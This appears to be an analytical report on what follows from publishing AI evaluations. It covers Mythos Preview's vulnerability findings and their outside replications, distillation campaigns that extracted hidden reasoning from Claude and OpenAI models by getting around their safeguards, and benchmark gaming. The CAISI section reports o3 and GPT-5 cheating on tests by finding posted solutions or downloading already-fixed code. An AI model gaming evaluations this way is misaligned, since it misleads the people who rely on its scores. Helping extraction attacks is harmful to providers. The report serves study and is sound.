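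Nearly five months after Glasswing began, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 fixed flaws in the ledger, although the dashboard's count was 421. The ledger also had 245 withdrawn entries, so he doubted Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of reviewed findings were real. This inference is weak because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and issues a new code. His comparison of severity ratings is more convincing. Among findings rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

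By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws, and maintainers had patched 629 of them, or about 12%. Most of the flaws Anthropic found, at least in open-source software, will probably stay hidden for some time.

### AISLE's replication

AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and fix software flaws, tested how exclusive the published abilities were to Mythos Preview. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder Stanislav Fort, focuses on two of Anthropic's examples. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that could let anyone on the internet take over certain servers.

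AISLE extracted the function that contained the flaw and gave it to eight models. It told them that the function handled network data, explained where a key value came from, and asked them to look for vulnerabilities. Each model got one prompt and no tools. All eight flagged the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

The OpenBSD flaw was harder. Only one of the eight models recovered the full explanation, and another recovered part of it. A third, which had done well on FreeBSD, described the code as "robust". The prompts often contained hints, such as a suggestion to consider "wraparound", which happens when a number gets too large for the space a program gives it. This is close to the central problem in the OpenBSD code, and someone who didn't already know the answer would have had no particular reason to mention it.

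AISLE also asked the models how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, after telling them which defenses were missing. Most gave sensible answers, but none found the approach Mythos Preview had used. AISLE didn't run any of the attacks they suggested.

The most serious criticism came from Chase Brower, who gave the *fixed* FreeBSD function to the smallest model and found that it still reported a vulnerability. AISLE then ran both versions through its models and published the results on April 9. These are the six models that it ran three times on each version:

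| Model | Flagged the flawed code | Wrongly flagged the fixed code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b (the smallest) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The last three models gave the same answer whether or not the flaw was there, so their success on the original test is very weak evidence that they can detect it. Fort suspects that the prompt made the models more likely to report a flaw. GPT-OSS-120b was right every time, and it was also the model that fully explained the OpenBSD flaw.

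### Vidoc's replication

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a more realistic test. Vidoc, which also sells AI security tools, used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with an open-source coding agent. It chose five of Anthropic's public examples that maintainers had already patched and ran each model three times on each.

Both models found the FreeBSD and Botan flaws in all three runs. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw every time, while GPT-5.4 never did. In the video library FFmpeg and the cryptography library wolfSSL, both models came close to the flaws without identifying them. Scanning a file cost less than $30.

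Vidoc's prompts gave less help than AISLE's. They named the file to examine and told the model to concentrate on one section, but the same model, rather than a person, had divided the file into sections in an earlier step. A separate copy of the model then examined each section. The model could look at other files in the project, and the Botan prompt gave extra help by naming a second file to consult.

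Vidoc still chose the file, knowing it contained a serious flaw. It also doesn't say how many false positives the models produced. The FreeBSD file had 42 sections, and if the models had reported a dozen imaginary flaws in the other 41, someone who didn't know where the real flaw was would have had to check them all. Vidoc didn't try to reproduce Anthropic's exploit, and says that its result doesn't show an equal ability to automate attacks.

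### How much did the replications match?

Finding a flaw in a function that someone has picked out is much easier than finding it in a whole codebase. Suppose a codebase has 10,000 functions and one of them contains a serious flaw. A model that always spots the flaw but flags 5% of safe functions would produce about 500 false alarms. If it flagged safe functions as often as AISLE's six models flagged the fixed FreeBSD code (12 of 18 runs), it would produce nearly 6,700. The real rate would probably be lower, because a recently fixed function looks more like a flawed one than most safe functions do. But even a few hundred false alarms would be a lot of work for a human reviewer.

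Fort accepts that AISLE's results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. He replies that the surrounding system, or scaffold, should choose where to look. A good scaffold narrows the search before giving a model a particular piece of code, and Anthropic's scaffold ranks files and gives each copy of the model one file to study. He also argues that cheap models can make up for their lower intelligence by searching everywhere.

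I think Fort is right that the system matters a great deal, but his experiment doesn't show that a system built on small models would work. A scaffold can point a model to a promising file, but it can't hint at the right type of error without giving the same hint for thousands of other functions, which would probably create more false alarms. Anthropic's scaffold could also run the program and check whether it crashed, which removed many false alarms that AISLE's single prompts couldn't catch.

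AISLE has better evidence from its own work. Since mid-2025, its system, which uses models from several developers, has found more than 180 vulnerabilities, confirmed by outsiders, in over 30 projects. Garrity mentions a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. AISLE found these flaws without being told where they were, and it started months before Anthropic published anything about Mythos Preview. This is good evidence that other companies could already find serious flaws in real software, though not that they could do it as well or as cheaply as Mythos Preview.

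Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic had themselves written that Opus 4.6 found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked, and they urged defenders to start using public models immediately. The largest gap they reported between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was in writing exploits, which neither replication really tested. They noted that an independent company had got Opus 4.6 to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but only with human guidance, which Mythos Preview didn't need.

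Some commentators drew stronger conclusions from the replications than the evidence supports. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) cited AISLE's work as a reason to doubt how much of an advance the new models were, without mentioning that AISLE had isolated the code. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. AISLE's experiment can't support that claim, because AISLE didn't test Mythos Preview or ask any model to search a whole codebase. Anthropic's own comparison suggests that Mythos is better, but outsiders haven't been able to repeat it.

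The replications do show how useful a published example can be to other developers. It gives them a test with a known answer, so they can adjust their models and scaffolds until they find the flaw. It's unusually clear that Anthropic's publication caused these two projects, since both companies name it as their reason and use the same flaws. Both companies also had something to gain, since each sells a system built around AI models and concluded that the system matters more than the model.

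### Did publication help defenders or attackers more?

The best evidence of a benefit to defenders comes from organizations that could use the model. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, who said that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla got this result through access to the model, which Anthropic could have provided without publishing any scores.

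Publication mattered more for defenders who had no access. They learned that they should install security updates faster, because Mythos Preview could turn some published fixes into working attacks in less than a day for under $2,000. They also learned that public models could already find many flaws in their code. There is little evidence about how many companies acted on this advice.

Defenders outside the program could also have used more detail. At first, confidentiality agreements limited what Glasswing's members could share. Tech Brew reports that Anthropic later let them share findings and best practices with other companies and the public, and that Anthropic said the partners had asked for the restrictions. Six months after the announcement, Anthropic opened its most capable cyber models to security professionals who pass vetting.

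Attackers learned that the ability existed, roughly what it cost and how Anthropic had organized the search. The outline of the scaffold probably taught experts little, since Fort says the scaffold was very close to what AISLE and others had already built. Less experienced attackers may have learned more, but they still lacked a model that could reliably write exploits, and open-weight models tend to lag behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks.

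The publicity may also have made Mythos Preview a target. Techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* (2026) reports that outsiders secretly gained access to the model and argues that Anthropic had invited this by describing it as too dangerous to release. Techyes is a weak source and offers no evidence of what the outsiders wanted. The model's existence had leaked before the announcement, so the intruders could have become interested in it without reading Anthropic's results.

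## Do rival developers use published strengths to decide what to copy?

AISLE and Vidoc used Anthropic's published examples to find out what existing models could do. A rival developer may want to go further and give its own model an ability it has read about, for example through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. In 2026, American developers and government agencies accused eight Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission. The accusers describe campaigns aimed largely at things those models were known to do well, but nobody has shown that the companies learned of these strengths from published evaluations.

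### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer gives many tasks to a strong model, called the teacher, and saves its responses. It then trains a weaker model, the student, to produce similar responses. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts or write new tasks for it to practice on. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that secretly distill a competitor's model, often through fake accounts and in breach of the terms of service.

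The most valuable output to collect from a teacher model is the reasoning it writes before answering, because a student model trained only on answers to hard problems learns little about how to solve new ones. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore encrypt their models' raw reasoning, and rivals have tried to trick the models into revealing it.

Knowing where the teacher model is ahead helps a rival decide what to ask it. Suppose a rival can collect a million exchanges before the provider blocks it, and the teacher is better than the rival's own model at three abilities out of ten. If the rival doesn't know which three, it might spread its requests evenly and collect 100,000 exchanges on each ability. The 700,000 exchanges on the other seven abilities would teach its model little. If it knew which three, it could collect about 333,000 exchanges on each. A rival can get roughly this information for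 free from a table of evaluation scores.

Rivals have less need to target particular subjects if what a student model learns in one subject carries over to others. Anthropic says its own research found that distilling a frontier model can help a student achieve dangerous abilities in biology or cybersecurity, even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. A rival that collects examples of good general reasoning may therefore not need to know exactly which subjects the teacher model leads in.

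### The accusations of February 2026

On February 12, OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo accusing the Chinese developer DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on American models, as reported in The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). According to Lawfare, Google described a campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini models.

On February 23, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs reached it through resellers. Anthropic said all three had targeted Claude's "most differentiated capabilities", namely agentic reasoning, tool use and coding.

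The three labs' interests differed in other ways. MiniMax generated over 13 million of the exchanges and focused on coding agents and tools. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, generated over 3.4 million and also targeted data analysis, computer vision and agents that can operate a computer. DeepSeek generated just over 150,000. It used Claude to grade answers and to produce censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents.

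Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

### Seven labs by September

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes further campaigns by the same three labs and by Alibaba, Zhipu (known outside China as Z.ai), Xiaomi and SenseTime. Anthropic gave figures for five of the seven:

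| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | What the lab collected, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Reasoning on software engineering, agentic tasks and other long tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Reasoning, partly from its own customers' requests |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning, partly from requests by customers who used coding tools |
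| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, which it also used Claude to clean up for training |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Training data based on its users' conversations and coding sessions |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to intensity. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but DeepSeek averaged over 860,000 exchanges a day, while Moonshot averaged about 250,000 if its campaign ran for the full three months. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million a day. CyberScoop reported an earlier Anthropic estimate of 28.8 million exchanges over six weeks for Alibaba. Either the campaign grew or Anthropic later traced more of the traffic to Alibaba.

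Some of the exchanges are weak evidence of what a lab was aiming for. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. The customers chose what to ask, so the mix of subjects partly reflects their needs. But DeepSeek picked out customers who were using coding tools, which suggests that it particularly wanted coding data. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, so it could choose only from what resellers offered.

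Zhipu's later campaign is the most informative about how a lab picks its target. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity abilities of leading American models. It started with Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but Fable's cyber safeguards made the attempts less productive and Zhipu gave up. It then switched to another American developer's leading model and to the older Claude Opus 4.6, which it used mainly to grade the other model's answers. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees chose these two "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker".

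The US government has made similar accusations. In April, a White House memo accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed which American models each firm had targeted. CyberScoop reported that the agencies also claimed distillation was "the core" of the firms' development strategy.

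### OpenAI's campaign and the reports about GPT-6 Astra

On September 30, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract hidden reasoning from its models. The activity began on July 1 and rose sharply on July 24 and 25, when OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* added that OpenAI later found related activity among more than 15,000 users and had stopped it by July 28.

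OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of this activity to individuals associated with Moonshot but was unsure whether all the operators belonged to one group. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* points out that OpenAI didn't disclose how many of the users were linked to Moonshot, which models they targeted or how often they succeeded. The 16,000 requests are also few compared with the campaigns against Claude, in which Alibaba at its peak sent that many in about eight minutes.

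In late October, The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models, an upgraded version of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It cited unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models*. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters.

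OpenAI's September post doesn't confirm this report, because it describes activity in July and doesn't name the models involved. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data that would show the Astra campaigns took place. It also says that similar outputs from two models don't prove that one developer trained on the other's responses.

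### How well supported are the accusations?

In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation. The company denied that it had created Kimi K3 that way. At the time, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Kimi K3 "pretty good" but said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

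Others dispute how American companies describe the practice. A May commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai calls distillation a "widely accepted industry technique" and puts the phrase "intellectual property theft" in quotation marks. The American agencies agree that distillation is a legitimate technique. They object to fake accounts, disguised traffic and efforts to get around providers' controls, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* explains.

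Anthropic is the only source for the exchange counts in its reports. It says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, using IP addresses, account infrastructure and request metadata. In Moonshot's case, it says the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. This is the right kind of evidence for attribution, but outsiders can't inspect the records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the February report to argue for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

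OpenAI published even less. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company cited no technical evidence for blaming Moonshot and refused to provide any "for security reasons". Still, in the same summer, two companies with separate records accused Moonshot of trying to extract hidden reasoning. Their conclusions may not be fully independent, since American developers share information about distillation.

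In early July, outside researchers recovered hidden reasoning from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They could no longer do so after the companies acknowledged their report. This confirms that the weakness was real, but it doesn't show who exploited it.

### Did published scores guide the copying?

All three labs in Anthropic's February report targeted agentic reasoning, tool use or coding, where Claude was known to be strong. They could have chosen these abilities by looking at published scores, but also by using Claude or asking which abilities customers pay for.

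A lab with access to the teacher can measure the teacher's strengths with few requests. Comparing two models on ten abilities, with 500 questions per ability, would take 5,000 requests to the teacher. That is 0.5% of the million exchanges in the earlier example, and Alibaba at its peak rate would have sent them in under three minutes. The lab would still need good test questions, but many benchmarks are public.

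There is some evidence that labs test rivals' models themselves. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, it reported that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Moonshot's own evaluations. Anthropic says another lab sent over 12,000 trial requests to find out what would reveal Claude's reasoning before launching a larger campaign. Labs that run tests like these would gain little from reading others' published scores.

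Some of the targets are unlike anything in a typical table of scores. DeepSeek's interest in censorship-safe alternatives probably came from the rules its products must follow. DeepSeek may have used Claude as a grader because it needed one for training, whether or not any published test ranked Claude first at grading.

MiniMax's change of target within 24 hours is more suggestive, because it shows the company was watching Anthropic's announcements closely. But developers usually publish a model's scores on the day they release it, so the timing can't show whether MiniMax was responding to the scores or just to the release. MiniMax may have had a policy of always using the newest Claude model, or it may have spent part of the day testing the new one. Anthropic hasn't disclosed which requests MiniMax moved to the new model. If they were mostly on the subjects where the published scores had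 improved most, that would be a reason to suspect MiniMax used the scores.

Published results could matter more when a rival can't use the model. Anthropic published the cyber results of Claude Mythos Preview in April but kept the model restricted. Zhipu's cyber campaign came later, and Zhipu may have concluded from the results that cyber ability was worth pursuing. But Anthropic doesn't report why Zhipu chose cybersecurity, and a company could want that ability for many other reasons. The results weren't enough to let anyone copy Mythos Preview itself, and Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against its restricted Mythos models.

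Zhipu's researchers turned public datasets of software vulnerabilities into hacking challenges, then collected an American model's solutions. This is the clearest link in Anthropic's account between public information and the content of a campaign, because the datasets helped Zhipu decide what to ask. However, the datasets describe flaws in software and don't show which AI model is best at finding them.

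Without internal documents in which a lab's staff cite a published score, the best test would use scores published at a different time from the model's release. For example, an outside evaluator might report that a model released a month earlier is unusually good at analyzing spreadsheets. If distillers' requests about spreadsheets rose sharply over the next few days while their other requests stayed level, the report would be a likely cause, especially if the same thing happened after several such reports.

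A mistaken score could provide even stronger evidence. If an evaluator overstated a model's ability at a task and distillers then rushed to collect its outputs on that task, they probably relied on the published score, because their own tests would have shown that the model was weaker. Anthropic and OpenAI could look for both patterns, since they know when each suspicious request arrived and what it was about.

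### How developers are trying to prevent copying

Anthropic's October figures suggest that a provider can make copying much harder. On October 12, it announced that new safeguards had reduced the reasoning data harvested from Claude by 90% to 99%, as reported in The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The safeguards work in three ways:

- Claude shows users a summary of its reasoning, and Anthropic limits how accounts can move or reuse the encrypted original.
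- Two automated classifiers look for attempts to extract the reasoning and block them.
- Anthropic links suspicious accounts to one another, bans them and can require users to prove their identity.

The link between accounts matters because a single request, such as one to analyze some data carefully, often looks innocent until hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it. Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of the start of a campaign. Since September 24, it has also charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive.

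KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* stresses that Anthropic measured the claimed reduction itself, on its own platform. Nobody has audited the figure, and it presumably leaves out extraction that Anthropic fails to notice. The range is also wide, since someone who used to harvest 100 million tokens of reasoning would get 10 million after a 90% reduction but only 1 million after a 99% reduction. Even a 99% reduction might leave enough to be useful, because Anthropic found that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic also doesn't know how long its defenses will hold against new techniques.

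Some of the burden falls on honest customers. Anthropic puts the classifiers' false-positive rate below 0.1%, so they could wrongly block up to 1,000 of every million legitimate requests. Some developers have had to change their software to fit the new limits. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic gave up significant revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic.

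OpenAI responded similarly. It banned or restricted fraudulent accounts, tightened its sign-up controls and closed a route that let someone recover another user's hidden reasoning. It still has to ensure that its models have the same protections when partner companies host them. Developers also share what they learn, because a distiller banned by one provider can go to another. Anthropic has passed technical indicators to other labs, cloud companies and authorities, and OpenAI shared its findings through the Frontier Model Forum and government channels.

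None of the countermeasures in Anthropic's February and September reports involves publishing fewer evaluation results. Anthropic may think scores make little difference to distillers, or it may need scores to attract customers.

Anonymous sources cited in the October reports about Astra said that Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the Chinese labs toward OpenAI, whose defenses they considered looser. But people linked to Moonshot were already trying to extract reasoning from OpenAI's models in July, before Anthropic introduced some of its strictest limits at the end of August. Moonshot may have targeted OpenAI more afterward, but those limits were not why it started.

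The claim fits what Anthropic observed at Zhipu, whose employees abandoned a stronger model for ones they could copy more easily. If other labs choose the same way, a public comparison of how well each provider resists distillation would probably help them more than another capability score.

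## How do rivals raise a published score without matching the ability?

A rival developer can see from a published score which test customers are looking at and what number it has to beat. It can build a better model, but raising only the score is often easier. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target.

### Ways to a higher score

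Take a benchmark that asks a model to fix 500 software bugs. A developer's score can rise in four ways without the model becoming much better at programming:

- The developer trains the model on thousands of similar bugs, in the same format and with the same kind of automatic check. Researchers call this training on the test task.
- The model sees some of the 500 bugs and their fixes during training. This is contamination, and it can happen by accident.
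- The developer tests many versions of the model and publishes only the best result.
- The developer runs several benchmarks and publishes the ones on which its model looks good.

Most leaderboards have no rule against choosing among model versions or benchmarks. Training on tasks similar to the test questions usually breaks no rule either, and it may make the model somewhat better at real work. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) note in *Leaderboard Incentives* that such training is hard to detect, because the developer never uses the test questions.

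### Testing many versions and publishing one

Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. A statistical method called Bradley-Terry turns the votes into scores, so that beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of their direct comparisons.

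*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records covering 2 million of these comparisons and 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some companies tested many private versions of a model and published a score for only one. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google had ten in early 2025, and academic labs had none.

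A company can raise its published score by submitting many versions of a model and publishing only the best result, even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose it submits 27 identical copies of a model whose true score is 1,200, and chance in the voting shifts each measured score with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest of the 27 scores will be about 20 points above the true score.

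Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale with two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly attributes the gap between the identical copies to ordinary noise, since their margins of error overlap. But a company that can choose which score to publish still benefits from that noise, because it can publish the highest one.

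LMArena has a stronger case on the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena replies that the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks toward zero as new visitors vote on the released model.

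Fresh votes remove the luck, but if the versions really differ, the company keeps the advantage of having found the one that Arena visitors like best. LMArena considers this a good thing because it helps companies release their best model. Whether LMArena is right depends on how well visitors' tastes match what customers need.

The two sides also disagree about fairness. LMArena says it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer can submit as many versions as the site has room for. Several of Singh's coauthors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They say they learned that other developers were testing multiple versions only when they complained about how rarely the Arena showed their model.

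LMArena first responded that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The blogger Simon Willison objected that this didn't address the real problem, which was that companies could still test dozens of models and quietly drop all but the best. LMArena has since promised that if a company tests more than ten versions at once, it will mark the released model's score as provisional until that model has 2,000 new votes. A company that tests exactly ten can avoid the label. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score and to cap private testing, for instance at three versions at once.

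Their paper also describes a possible direct response to a rival's score. A Google model took first place on November 14, 2024, OpenAI took it on November 20, and a different Google model took it back a day later. Google can't have built a model in a day, so it probably had another version ready. It may have released that version because of OpenAI's result, or it may have already planned the date.

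### Learning what the voters ask

A company with many models on the Arena also sees more of the questions visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data. This data is useful for training because the questions repeat. In a sample of prompts sent to Cohere's models, 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

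To measure how much such data could help, the team trained three versions of a small model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training material. Another AI model compared each version's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the Arena. The team also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
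|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model's win rate on Arena-Hard more than doubled, while its MMLU score fell slightly. LMArena objects that Arena-Hard involves no human voters, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen on the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues had already reported that rankings on the two are 98.6% correlated, but that correlation comes from ordinary models and could weaken for a model trained on Arena data. MMLU is also only one exam, so the model may have improved at things it doesn't test. The experiment shows that a developer could raise a score this way, but it doesn't show that any company has done so.

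### Faulty tasks and remembered answers

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from public software projects. A model gets a description of each bug and the code as it was before the repair, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI released this version in 2024, and developers widely used it to advertise their models' coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and urged others to stop too.

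OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. One is that many tasks were faulty. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded details that the description never mentioned, such as a function with a particular name, and so rejected fixes that worked.
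- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description hadn't asked for.
- In 5.1%, there were other problems.

OpenAI picked these tasks because models struggled with them, so the share of faulty tasks is probably much lower among the other 362. But the 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that passed every task except these would score 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

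The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task to find out what they had memorized. All three reproduced fixes or descriptions for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID.

If a test demands a function name that the task description leaves out, a model that remembers the original fix has a large advantage over one that has to work the problem out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning drew on the software's later release notes. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points on the benchmark, slightly more than the 6 points by which the record had risen over the previous six months.

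OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI had found some contamination there too, but the cases were rarer and milder. Later in 2026 it audited SWE-bench Pro as well, after the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the process. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents, supervised by a researcher, then investigated the flagged tasks and judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation because of these faults, not because of contamination.

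The best model scored 80.3%, which means it passed about 587 tasks. Even on the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some tests were too lenient and let incomplete fixes pass. In other cases the model may have guessed or remembered the missing requirement, and the audit doesn't separate these explanations.

Neither audit shows that a developer set out to inflate its score. Faulty tasks are mistakes by the people who built the benchmark. Contamination is to be expected when a benchmark uses public code that many developers train on. A developer that deliberately trained on the answers would leave similar traces, so only evidence about how it chose its training data could show whether the contamination was deliberate. OpenAI competes with the other companies whose models it tested, but it also reported contamination in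 its own models.

### Answers that models find during a test

A model can also look up the answer while taking the test. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), searched records of the center's past evaluations for such cases. They define evaluation cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the task is meant to measure and how the evaluator set it up.

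One of the benchmarks was Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from past hacking competitions. Participants had posted their solutions online, and CAISI found that GPT-5 had used them to solve a challenge three times and o3 once. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice downloaded a newer version of the software that already included the bug fix. CAISI had left internet access on because the models needed to install other software.

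This differs from contamination in training because it can happen even if the benchmark is newer than the model. It can also happen without the developer's knowledge. The search found it in only 0.3% of the Cybench records and 0.1% of the SWE-bench Verified records, but could have missed cases. Effects that small would rarely change a ranking. However, the only models that succeeded by finding Cybench solutions online were o3 and GPT-5, two of the most capable in the sample, so the problem may grow as models improve.

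### Choosing which benchmarks to show

A company can also improve its image without changing a model or a score, by publishing only the benchmarks on which it leads. Suppose two companies test equally good models on 20 benchmarks, and chance decides which model scores higher on each. Each company will lead on about ten, and both can truthfully publish a table that shows their own model ahead on every benchmark listed.

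In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one announcement. Even the most popular, a math competition called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

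Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench measures coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it described it as a coding test, while others called it a test of reasoning or of agents. Developers also created or helped create 36 of the benchmarks that they then used to promote their own models.

This makes it hard for buyers to compare models, but it doesn't prove that developers hide bad results. Their products differ, and 28.1% of the benchmarks had only come out that year, so rivals had little time to adopt them. The study also left out system cards, which often contain many more results. Some companies publish unflattering comparisons, as Anthropic did with AutomationBench.

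Rivals have reason to seek high scores on a popular test even after critics find fault with it. In July 2025, the research group FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. More than 60% of the exam's appearances in the announcements came after that estimate. None of the 231 benchmarks tested safety, so the announcements gave rivals little reason to compete on safeguards.

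### Why the race for points doesn't settle

Chen and colleagues use game theory to explain why developers keep spending on scores. In their game, a benchmark designer chooses the rules of a test without knowing the true quality of each developer's model. The developers, who know the quality of every model, then simultaneously decide how much to spend on training that raises only the test score. Each receives a reward that depends on its rank, minus what it spent.

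Suppose developer A's model has a true quality of 70 and developer B's has 60. Each extra point on the test costs $1 million, and first place is worth $20 million more than second.

1. B buys 15 points and leads by 75 to 70. It has paid $15 million for a prize of $20 million, though its model is no better than before.
2. A buys 6 points and leads by 76 to 75.
3. B now needs 17 points in total, which still costs less than the prize, so it buys two more. The two go on overtaking each other until A has bought 10 points and stands at 80.
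4. B would have to spend $21 million to get ahead. It gives up and spends nothing.
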